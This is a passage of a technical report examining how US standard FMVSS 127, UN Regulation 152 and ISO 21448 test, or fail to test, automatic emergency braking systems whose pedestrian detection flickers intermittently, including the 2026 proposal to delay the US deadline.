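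How much flicker a car can have and still pass depends on the test. In the test with a standing adult, the standard fixes the approach from four seconds before contact. At 55 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs to start only 1.1 seconds before contact, so it could miss the mannequin for almost three seconds and still stop if it then braked fully at once. The child test is much stricter. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the path of the car's centre, and a child at 5 km/h covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car has about 0.6 seconds to detect the child, confirm the detection and build up brake force, or slightly longer if slowing down lets the child walk clear. The standard doesn't mention gaps in detection, but a gap of half a second would use up nearly all of that time.

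The standard doesn't test how long the car holds its brakes. A run with a standing mannequin ends when the car "comes to a complete stop without making contact". A run with a crossing mannequin can also end when the mannequin has left the car's path. A car that moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, as the Cruise car did, would already have passed. UN Regulation 157 at least ties the end of an emergency manoeuvre to the risk disappearing.

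### Two tests for false braking

The false-activation tests use two scenes, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a 2.4 by 3.7 metre steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The automatic system must not add 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. The limit applies to peak deceleration, not its duration. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared on weak evidence, as in the staged scheme described earlier, would therefore stay within the limit.

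Two fixed scenes can't measure how often a car brakes for random false detections. At the 11 false alarms an hour calculated earlier for the two-in-four rule, only about 1.5 per cent of five-second runs would contain one. The car would pass almost every run but still brake for nothing several times on an ordinary trip.

The tests also leave out some of the places where drivers report false braking. In comments on a separate proposal for heavy trucks, drivers described braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Neither situation can arise in Standard 127's tests, which require a straight approach and a track without bridges or overhead signs.

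The requirement most relevant to flicker is that the system must continuously check for malfunctions, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and show the driver a warning light if it finds one. This would cover dirt on a camera but probably not flicker in a clean, working detector. The rule doesn't require the car to slow down or hold its brakes in response, and a warning light is no use in a car without a driver.

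### When the standard takes effect

The agency adopted the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in the test with the hidden child (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Vehicles built from 1 September 2029 must comply, though small manufacturers have an extra year.

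On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the 2029 deadline to 1 September 2031, or 2032 for small manufacturers. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking, although the headline of NHTSA's own press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) had explained in April that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a change.

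CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that, to justify the extension, the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which the systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Both conditions bear on flicker, at least indirectly, because low light increases camera noise and high speed leaves less time to recover from a gap in detection. Recordings of the detector output in those tests would show whether the cars lost the pedestrian intermittently, never detected her, or simply braked too late.

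The proposal would also add a procedure to verify that the system detects malfunctions. That could improve how vehicles respond to a blocked sensor, but it would cover flicker only if the agency treated unstable detections from a working sensor as a malfunction.

The car industry argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the case has been suspended since that February. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the group considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. Its head also said that without substantial changes, cars with these systems will drive unpredictably and erratically. NHTSA had estimated that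 the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The warning about erratic driving is plausible if it refers to false braking, since manufacturers have a reason to make a system brake on weaker evidence if it must never touch the mannequin. But the standard's two false-activation scenes can't show whether the warning is right. Testers would need to measure how often cars brake falsely over many miles of ordinary driving, using the same settings that pass the pedestrian tests.

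### UN Regulation 152 and ISO 21448

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans in Europe and other markets that apply UN vehicle rules. Like the US standard, it tests the result of a whole approach to a pedestrian target, but it allows some impact speed in the faster tests, while the US standard allows none. Its main pedestrian requirement applies to an unobstructed pedestrian in an unambiguous situation, which is almost the opposite of a test with flickering detections. It allows occasional failures, since a manufacturer can repeat a failed run as long as the overall share of failures stays small.

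That allowance could hide a flicker problem. A system that fails 5 per cent of its runs because a long detection gap comes at the wrong moment would still pass two runs in a row about 90 per cent of the time, and an examiner who saw one failure might treat it as bad luck. Manufacturers must also show, partly through an assessment of the design, that their systems avoid braking when there is no risk of a collision. An examiner could ask about intermittent detections during that assessment, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a gap length or a miss rate to test.

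ISO 21448, published in 2022, fits the problem better because it covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality. In the standard's terms, a detector that loses a pedestrian in low sun has a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. The developer has to look for such conditions, estimate the risk, improve the design and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search must cover both known conditions and those nobody has yet identified.

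A developer who follows ISO 21448 would find it hard to justify leaving out intermittent detections, since they are a well-documented weakness of working detectors. But the standard sets out a process rather than a specific braking test, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. It does not specify a pedestrian scenario with a fixed detection gap, a number of seeds or a limit on brake reversals. One company could test gaps of up to two seconds at every stage of a stop, while another could test a few single-frame misses and argue that longer ones are rare. An assessor would have to judge the second company's argument from its data on how long the gaps last.
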